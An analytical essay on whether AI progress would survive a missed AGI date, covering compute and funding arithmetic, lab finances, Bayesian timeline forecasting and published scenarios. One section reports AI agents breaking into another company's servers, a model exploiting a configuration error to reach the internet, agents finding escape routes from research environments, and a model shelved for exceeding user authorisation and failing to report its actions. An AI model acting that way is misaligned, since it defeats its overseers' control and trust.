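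## Whether money, chips and permission outlast a disappointment

Even a fairly weak loop of AI-run research gives rapid progress as long as laboratories keep buying more chips. How long they can continue depends on who pays for the chips, how many the factories can make, and whether anybody orders the work to stop.

### How much of the growth comes from spending

Effective compute grows for three reasons, and Genewein and colleagues multiply the three rates together. In a typical year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each calculation:

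1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year and warn that the uncertainty in the factors compounds. For example, they cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year rather than threefold, which would double the total.

If nothing blocks the trend, they expect effective compute to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. The table shows how long the same increase would take if some of the growth stopped.

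| What happens | Growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25 times a year | 2.9 years |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times a year | 4.6 years |
| Spending stops growing, and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year | 2.25 times a year | 8.5 years |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 times a year | 17 years |

A thousandfold rise would add about 45 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, at Cunningham and colleagues' rate of about 15 points for each tenfold gain. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Another improvement of that size would arrive around late 2029 if all three trends continued, or in 2035 in the 8.5-year case.

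If investors only stop increasing their spending, the delay is less than two years. Even if laboratories cut their spending on computing by 80% after a failure and then keep it level, improvements in hardware and algorithms would make up for the cut in about 13 months, assuming they continue at the usual rates.

If funding fell, researchers would have less computing for experiments, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly than usual. Most of the damage from the lost funding would come from this slowdown.

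### The argument about 2030

Some people think spending can't keep growing at this pace even if nobody is disappointed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and gave one section the heading "this decade or bust". According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected growth in effective compute to slow once the largest training runs cost about a trillion dollars. If costs kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a trillion-dollar run would be followed three years later by one costing nearly $16 trillion, or roughly half of annual US economic output.

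He concluded that we should spread the probability of AGI evenly over orders of magnitude of effective compute, not over years. If each tenfold increase brings a 10% chance of AGI, the chance is about 10.5% a year with 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute and about 3.5% a year with 2.25-fold growth.

Benjamin Todd gave a more detailed version in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He expects the current pace to last until at least 2028 and then sees several limits:

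- AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once they take up the rest, growth requires new factories. The factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML, which might allow world chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, total computing would grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with about threefold now.
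- At current rates of sale, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take 40%, which means building a lot of power plants.
- OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If a constant rate of progress requires the research workforce to double every one to three years, laboratories will eventually run out of talented people to hire.

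Todd estimates that the chip limit alone would make two years of progress take three to five years. If the supply of researchers also slowed dramatically, the same progress might take five to seven years. So a laboratory that failed to reach AGI by 2030 would probably progress more slowly on its next attempt, even if investors kept funding it, unless AI was by then doing enough of the research to compensate.

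The essay *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth in pretraining compute beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050. This roughly matches the arithmetic, since a thousandfold rise in raw computing takes five years at fourfold annual growth but 17 years at 1.5-fold.

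The argument that growth in inputs must slow is strong, because nobody can multiply spending by 2.5 every year indefinitely. The date is much less certain. Todd himself points out that TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in five years and that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies with trillions in revenue could pay for more chip factories and power plants, though these would take years to build.

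It is also less clear that the yearly chance of success falls with the growth rate. It does if AGI requires a particular amount of effective compute, since slower growth takes longer to get there. But if AGI requires an idea that researchers find by trying many things, the number of experiments per year matters more, and that number would be higher in 2031 than ever before even if it had stopped growing. Someone who holds the delayed-jump view can therefore accept everything Todd says about chips without expecting the chance of finding the missing idea to fall each year.

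### Slower computing, slower time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has three steps:

1. A system's time horizon depends on the effective compute used to train it.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and the only input that limits experiments is computing. After a while, the growth rate of algorithms settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing.
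3. Time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments each keep their share of the total, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing.

If computing doubles once a year instead of twice, its growth rate halves, and a time horizon that used to double every seven months would double every 14 months.

The same reasoning supports the 8.5-year case in the table. Suppose growth in computing falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, as Todd thinks it might. If algorithms slow in proportion, their growth also falls from threefold to 1.5-fold. So halving the rate for algorithms isn't especially pessimistic, at least for people who think computing limits research.

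To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, and they don't regard two families as decisive.

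They then used OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown begins.

The delay should be smaller from today's starting point. Todd puts the best systems' 80% time horizon at three hours in September 2026, with a doubling time of four months. Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, would take 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at the current pace. If growth in computing halved at once, it would take 46 months, a delay of about two years. If that growth slowed only in 2029, systems would already have passed the milestone.

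The four-month pace may not last, though. Part of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of training compute, so its share could grow quickly. It now uses more than half, so it can only grow about as fast as total training compute.

The model's second step raises a bigger question because it assumes that extra research labour does nothing without extra chips, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a version in which labour matters too. In that version, the forecast hardly changes if human and AI researchers also become scarcer after a disappointment, but the delays are shorter if AI labour keeps growing while growth in chips slows. Their forecast therefore applies to a failure that leaves behind a system of limited use in research.

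### Bengio's wall and Cahn's investments

A gradual slowdown depends on investors continuing to fund AI. In *‘We could hit a wall’*, Milmo reported in January 2026 that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning some unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution. Bengio warned that this could cause a financial crash, because many of the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at the present pace. But he called this a minority scenario and thought continued progress more likely.

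The amounts are large enough to cause trouble. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected companies to spend $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028, with businesses such as Alphabet and Microsoft covering about half from their own cash. The rest has to come from sources such as private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). JP Morgan estimated that AI-related sectors account for about 15% of US investment-grade debt. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology thought that if AGI failed to arrive on time, the trouble could spread through several debt markets at once.

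Debt makes it harder for a company to outlast a disappointment because lenders must be repaid on a fixed date. Alphabet can live on its advertising income while it waits three years for a better model, but a data-centre operator that has borrowed against a contract with one AI company may go out of business before then.

David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, goes further than Bengio. He wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments now proposed for the coming decade. If he is right, a failed attempt at AGI leads to a crash even if it produces a very good system.

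If $2.9 trillion of data centres last five years on average, their owners need about $580 billion a year to recover the cost, before paying for electricity or staff. Todd puts revenue from frontier AI at about $100 billion a year, so it would need to grow nearly sixfold. It has been growing more than threefold a year, and at that rate it would take about 20 months. The companies also use some of the data centres for other things, such as choosing advertisements, so AI products would need to earn less than this.

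So Cahn's claim seems too strong for the spending planned up to 2028. Sixfold growth would be remarkable, but it doesn't obviously require a system that can do everyone's job. The technology analyst Benedict Evans similarly told Milmo that one can think generative AI is a big thing without believing in AGI. He compared the spending with oil and gas extraction, which costs about $600 billion a year. Cahn's claim is much more plausible if spending keeps multiplying after 2028, because only something close to AGI could earn trillions of dollars a year.

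### What Anthropic's listing revealed

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first of the leading AI laboratories to sell shares to the public, and so had to publish its accounts. *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. That nearly matches the $34.5 billion the company had projected for the whole of 2027, according to a 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The case for AGI by 2030*.

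But growth had slowed by the autumn. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. This implies about $11.5 billion for the second quarter and $4.7 billion for the first, so revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. Revenue also rose by fewer dollars in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion). An investor who had extrapolated from the spring would have been disappointed, although growth of 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year and one quarter doesn't establish a trend.

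Whether Anthropic was making money depended on which costs one counted. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year. A News reports a net loss of $104 billion for nine months. Almost all of that loss came from convertible notes and similar agreements, whose value rose with the company's. The rest was nearly $10 billion.

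Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. It has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than it owes for computing alone in that time. The share sale and a private placement raised more than $107 billion, so Anthropic could pay for that year, but it could not keep paying for long without more growth or more investors.

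Investors were still willing to buy Anthropic's shares when the Nasdaq index had lost more than 11% since early October. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), although US indexes were at seven-month lows on the day the company listed (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Prospective buyers had, however, lowered their valuations from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

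This is fairly good evidence that a moderate fall in share prices doesn't cut off a leading laboratory's funding, but weaker evidence that investors believe in the technology. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which have to buy whatever is in the index, would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. An analyst also thought that some buyers just didn't want to miss a rare opportunity.

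OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it is not publicly traded. According to a source who spoke to Reuters, it told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its listing until 2027.

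### Whether paying customers prevent a winter

Current revenue makes AI's position different from that of some of the earlier failures. ALPAC could end most American work on machine translation by persuading a few government funders, because nobody else was paying much for it. No committee could end work on today's AI that way, because many thousands of companies pay for it every month. A News reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, with none contributing more than 10%.

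The comparison with expert systems is stronger. They also had paying customers, most of whom left when the systems proved brittle and expensive to maintain. Today's systems handle unfamiliar cases better, and customers who pay by usage can stop paying as soon as they find a system useless, whereas in 1985 a company might have spent millions on an expert system before finding out whether it worked. Revenue that has lasted a year or two under usage-based pricing therefore probably reflects usefulness.

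Some of the revenue could still disappear in a crash. AI start-ups use investors' money to buy a lot of computing and access to models, and that spending would stop if the investors left. Some revenue also comes from circular deals, in which a chip maker such as Nvidia invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. Todd adds that if capabilities stop advancing, free models could catch up with the best paid ones and push prices down. People would then use AI as much as before, or more, but the laboratories would earn less from it.

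Revenue can sustain the level of spending much better than its growth. Anthropic's spending on infrastructure and computing was about $14 billion in the first nine months of 2026, well under half of its revenue. If every investor left and its customers stayed, the company could probably afford roughly its present computing, provided it could get out of its commitments, but it could not multiply its spending by 2.5 every year. So if customers stayed after a disappointment, the result would look more like the 4.6-year or 8.5-year case than an AI winter.

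### What the telecoms bust left behind

The collapse of the telecoms industry after 2000 is a useful comparison because it also followed a rush to build infrastructure ahead of demand. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was only about doubling each year.

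Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq fell 78%. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

The bust was a disaster for the people who had financed the network, but it caused only fairly minor disruption for users. The cables stayed in place, and their new owners had paid very little for them, so they could sell capacity cheaply. Better equipment at each end let the same fibre carry far more data, and traffic kept growing through the crash.

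An AI bust would leave less behind, because chips go out of date. If computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, then five years after a company buys a chip, the same computing power costs about 13% of what the company paid, and running the old chip can cost more in electricity than its work is worth. Buildings, grid connections and trained models last much longer.

A surviving laboratory might do very well for a few years, though. If a wave of bankruptcies halved the price of computing, a level budget would buy twice as much, a gain that normally takes 1.7 years of hardware progress. A small group with an unusual idea might get access to a cluster it could never have afforded during the boom. But chip makers might stop building factories in the meantime, as in Vinge's story, and then the price drop would not be repeated. Fibre didn't have this problem because there was already more of it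 than anybody needed for years.

### Stopping on purpose

A laboratory can also stop an attempt that is going well technically. OpenAI did this several times in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July and after it found signs that its Astra model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Training resumed under stricter security |
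| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Both resumed, without internet access |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

None of these pauses stopped all of OpenAI's work. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the first pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September pause was broader, and began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found several ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement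 that it had fixed these before training resumed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, but had not verified the company's repairs to those.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, saying that it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. The company released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scores 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development.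 Abandoning one model therefore didn't stop OpenAI from soon releasing a better one, as the compounding view would predict.

Some of the costs were permanent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards brought great cost and delays to frontier research, and estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Even if that applied to all of OpenAI's computing, a one-off loss of this size would set back elevenfold annual growth by only about four weeks.

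These were easy conditions for a recovery. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, its customers kept paying, and it still had its staff and chips. Its competitors were still working, which gave it a strong reason to be quick. We can't infer much from this about a stop that lasts for years or that a government imposes on everyone.

Financial commitments make a long voluntary stop harder. When Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. But the company has $70 billion in commitments due within a year, or about $2.7 billion every two weeks. Much of the computing this pays for would still serve customers during a pause in training, so not all the money would be wasted. On these figures, the company could afford to pause for two weeks, but it might not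 be able to afford two years unless it could sell the capacity it no longer needed.

The effect of a long stop depends a lot on what stops. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years but companies keep buying chips to run existing systems. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and spending grows 2.5-fold a year, about 14 times as much computing power would be available when the ban ended, and a laboratory could use a large part of it at once. This is another case of hardware overhang, and progress might jump.

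Restrictions on data centres, by contrast, would prevent the spare computing from building up. They may also be more likely, at least in the United States. According to Khaleej Times, doubts about data centres arguably helped the Democrats to their large victory in the midterm elections of November 2026. If local opposition delayed power plants and building permits, the limits that Todd expects around 2030 would arrive early and slow both the use of existing systems and the search for better ones.

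## How much a failure should change a forecast

When a laboratory misses its date for AGI, forecasters have to decide how much to lower their estimate of the chance of success in the following years. The simplest methods, which only count failures, support a smaller reduction than many people expect.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), so after three sunrises the chance of a fourth is 80%.

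*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's rule of succession to failures, counting each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the usual starting date for AI research, as one failed trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this result because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Somebody who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure becomes 99% if each trial is a month and 83% if each is two years, though nothing about AI has changed. Scott Alexander's use of Lindy's law to estimate the wait for a new paradigm has a similar weakness. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. It would be silly to expect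 it to last only one more month, because we know most buildings last longer.

### Seventy failed years

His solution is to choose the chance of success in the first trial, p, from what people knew about ambitious research before AI began. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(n + 1/p)

Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His central value for p is 1/300 a year, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first century. He based it partly on 11 successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, with an allowance for the fields that never succeeded. He calls all his arguments for the value fairly weak, and thinks anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 is reasonable.

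With p = 1/300 and 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370. The chance of failing ten more times is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

or 97.4%, because everything in between cancels. So the chance of AGI within ten years is about 2.6%. In 1956 it was about 3.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

| Chance given to the first year | Next ten years, as seen in 1956 | Next ten years, after 70 failures |
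|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure should lower the forecast much more for somebody who expected quick success than for somebody who always thought AGI would take centuries. If a forecaster now puts the chance at 1%, most of that pessimism must therefore come from an initial belief about how hard the problem was, rather than from the failures. One more year without success lowers the chance for the following year only from 1/370 to 1/371.

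The formula gives each failure a standard weight. Davidson thinks it would also be reasonable to give each one up to twice that weight. Doubling the weight lowers the ten-year chance to about 2.2%. He also tried starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. With p = 1/300, the 64 failures up to 2020 raised that probability only to 23%.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI was. Davidson's partial answer is that defining a trial as a month instead of a year lowers p, the chance that the first trial succeeds, and leaves the forecast the same. But the forecast still depends heavily on p, and other people could easily choose a value three times as high or as low.

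### Counting researchers or computing power

A few dozen people worked on AI in 1960, so it seems odd to count that year the same as a year with many thousands of researchers. An alternative is to count each year of work by one researcher as a trial. If the number of researchers grows 11% a year, about half of all the work falls in the last seven years, and failures in those years count for about as much as all the earlier ones together.

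Davidson rejects the idea that failure should leave the forecast unchanged. The idea implies that AGI was very likely to arrive in one particular decade and much less likely in the decades on either side, which is far too precise for a problem this uncertain. It also implies that after 1,000 years of failure with an ever larger workforce, people should be just as hopeful about the next year as before.

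He prefers to count each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. With steady growth, this gives the same number of trials every year. But AI research has grown by about 11% a year, against a typical 4.3% in other fields, so each year of it contains about 2.5 times as many trials as he assumed when he chose p. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40.

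This makes past failures count for more, lowering the chance of success over the 16 years by about a third, compared with a sixth when each trial is a calendar year. But it also means that many more trials lie ahead, which has a larger effect, so Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If a trial is a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run, the estimate is 15%, partly because he then gives half the weight to a much later starting date.

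Two people can use the same formula and get quite different answers if one says that AI has failed for 70 years and the other says that only the recent attempts had enough computing to count. The forecast also depends on future growth in computing. If that growth slows around 2030, as Benjamin Todd expects, each later year contains fewer trials.

Davidson combined the three ways of counting into an overall estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He calculated that this would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Most of that fall comes from having 11 years left instead of 16.

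### Near misses and total failures

Davidson asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much work had gone into AI and that AGI did not exist yet. They would not know whether the best program could barely stack blocks or could prove new theorems, so the General Problem Solver and GPT-6 Astra would both count simply as failed trials.

He did this on purpose, to get a starting point that other evidence could adjust, and he lists it among the method's weaknesses. Many people think the most important evidence is how close the systems are to AGI.

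An extension of his model shows how much it can matter. The extension assumes that AGI needs several independent parts, such as good memory and good planning, and that people have worked on each since 1956. The table uses Laplace's rule for each part, so the figures are too high, but the differences between rows are informative.

| Parts still missing in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
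| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Two extra missing parts lower the chance of AGI by 2036 about 25-fold, a far larger drop than 70 years of failure causes with any reasonable p. But nobody knows how many parts are missing, and the assumption that they are independent is very strong. The result is the same whether AGI needs three parts and researchers have found none, or needs 1,000 and they have found 997. Most people would expect the last three to be easier in the second case.

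### A missed date while capability rises

To use this sort of evidence, a forecaster needs at least two hypotheses. Suppose the approach of the invented laboratory that names 2028 is either "close", so that more work of the same kind leads to AGI within ten years, or "blocked", so that it needs an idea nobody has. Before the date, the forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. The laboratory has a 30% chance of meeting its date if its approach is close and no chance if it is blocked.

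Suppose a forecaster thinks an approach to AGI is equally likely to be close to succeeding or blocked. If it is close, there is a 70% chance that 2028 will still end without AGI, and if it is blocked, that outcome is certain. When 2028 ends without AGI, the probability that the approach is close therefore falls from 50% to 70/170, or 41%.

The forecaster also knows whether the laboratory's systems became more capable in the meantime. Suppose that, when a laboratory misses its date, an approach that is close has an 80% chance of showing a strong rise in capability and a 20% chance of showing no rise, while a blocked approach has a 40% chance of a strong rise and a 60% chance of none.

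| What the forecaster learns | Probability that the approach is close |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The date passes without AGI | 41% |
| The date passes, and capability has risen strongly | 58% |
| The date passes, and capability is flat | 19% |

A forecaster can therefore become more optimistic about the approach after a missed date, if there has been enough progress. This depends on the figure of 40%. On Steven Byrnes's view of language models, a strong rise in test scores is about as likely if the approach is blocked as if it is close, so the probability stays at 41% whatever the scores show. To persuade him, a laboratory would need progress that a blocked approach would be very unlikely to produce, such as a system that learns an unfamiliar job over several weeks.

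A real case may come by the middle of 2027, by which time Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects the company's prediction to be clearly wrong. It also expects very impressive systems by then, which might make engineers at AI companies about twice as fast and succeed more often than not at tasks that take an engineer a full day. If both things happen, the essay's forecast would not need to change, because this was the expected outcome. Anyone who thought Anthropic's prediction would probably come true would have to revise their forecast considerably.

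### One approach or all of them

A missed date can be strong evidence against one approach but weak evidence against AGI. But suppose a forecaster gives language models a 40% chance of leading to AGI within 20 years, gives all other approaches together a 20% chance, and treats the two as independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. If language models then clearly fail, the chance of AGI falls sharply, to 20%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the alternatives.

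The chance of AGI could fall further if the failure exposed a problem that every approach shares. For example, if language models failed because no one could tell good research from bad without years of experiments, a brain-like system would have the same problem. But the failure might also send money and researchers to the alternatives, which would raise their chance above 20%. Davidson's simple count cannot distinguish these cases, because it includes the failure of any approach only as another year without AGI.

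A failure is also stronger evidence against an approach that had a fair trial. The failure of neural networks in the 1990s was weak evidence about what they could do with more data and computing. Today's laboratories have had enormous resources, so a failure of language models would be more informative than most earlier failures.

### How far *AI 2027* missed

The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of the forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

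*AI 2027* gives a more detailed case. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario includes many figures that readers could check, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares these with what happened. Here are some of those figures.

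| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of $18 billion at the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion by June | October |
| A lead of three to nine months for one company | Zero to two months |

The authors estimate that AI progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify, and that most of the events they described happened on schedule. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The grade for time horizons was either 104% or 66%, because the graph that the authors originally published contained an error.

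Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. The respondents also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned. A forecaster who had checked only one of these predictions would have revised the other in the wrong direction.

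Kokotajlo uses the grade to set a new date. He writes down a detailed path, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then lengthens or shortens the rest to match. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 12 months from automated coding to superintelligence become about 18, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moves this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

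This uses the information about near misses that Davidson's method leaves out. But it assumes that the remaining work is like the work already done. A project that is 65% of the way to its goal could still be stopped by a different kind of problem.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the difference arose because it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had been inaccurate. It also recorded a clear miss, because China's government had not merged its AI companies into one project by mid-2026.

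Their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means an AI system so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The August forecasts were slightly earlier again. But the new grade itself moved his date by only one month, because he relied mostly on a separate model that gave nearly the same answer.

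Lifland had been more cautious from the start. Their original model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger version of this milestone, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for unforeseen faults in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

It would be wrong to say that the AI 2027 forecast has failed if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. Lifland told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for later comparing the forecasters' old "modal" date with their new medians. A modal date is the single most likely one, but it can still be improbable. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, and a lower chance in every other year, still thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive in 2027.

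The authors also say that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a missed date would not count against the forecasts if a government had stopped the work for two years. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecasts harder to test, because a missed date can nearly always be explained by some kind of delay.

### Dates that keep receding

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for 15 to 25 years ahead, which suggests that many people choose a comfortable distance instead of working out a date. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled non-experts', but AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

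A sound forecast can keep receding, though. In Davidson's formula with p = 1/300, the median wait was 299 years in 1956 and is 369 years now, so each failed year adds a year to the wait and makes the predicted date two years later. Somebody who said "20 years" in both 1970 and 1990 made the date 20 years later, where the formula would have made it 40 years later, and would have needed some evidence of progress to justify the smaller shift.

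## How published forecasts compare stagnation with an intelligence explosion

A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not cover what happens if it has not arrived by then. Governments and research groups have described several possibilities, usually as scenarios. A forecast gives a probability or a date, but a scenario only describes a possible future, so a government can publish a scenario about an intelligence explosion without predicting one.

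Three sets of scenarios range from stagnation or slowdown to very rapid progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five, as does *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. None assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence too uncertain for that, and GO-Science left likelihoods out of its scope.

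The probabilities come from other places: surveys of experts, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and small teams such as AI Futures Project.

### Fourteen futures

| Scenario | The frontier by about 2030 | Main cause | Use and jobs | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: Progress Stalls | Much as in 2025 | Current methods reach a limit, or money or permission runs out | Existing uses spread | May collapse or stay high |
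| OECD: Progress Slows | Better, but gains come more slowly | Researchers have made the easy gains | Assistants for tasks of hours or days | Weakens as returns fall |
| OECD: Progress Continues | As large a gain as in 2020–2025 | Larger training runs or new algorithms | Month-long digital projects with little supervision | Continues |
| OECD: Progress Accelerates | Human level in most or all cognitive abilities | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's help with research | Almost all professional work on a computer | May accelerate |
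| UK: Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | Limits on chips, data and current designs | Wide use with little autonomy, few job losses | Correction in 2028, mostly over by 2030 |
| UK: Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 | Conflict disrupts the supply of chips | Deeper use, layoffs in exposed sectors | Leading companies lose value in 2028 |
| UK: Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | Scaling and better algorithms | People stay involved, unemployment is stable | Economic boom, but too few data centres |
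| UK: Transformation Economy | The same, from 2029 | Scaling and better algorithms | AI replaces many office workers | Two US companies dominate |
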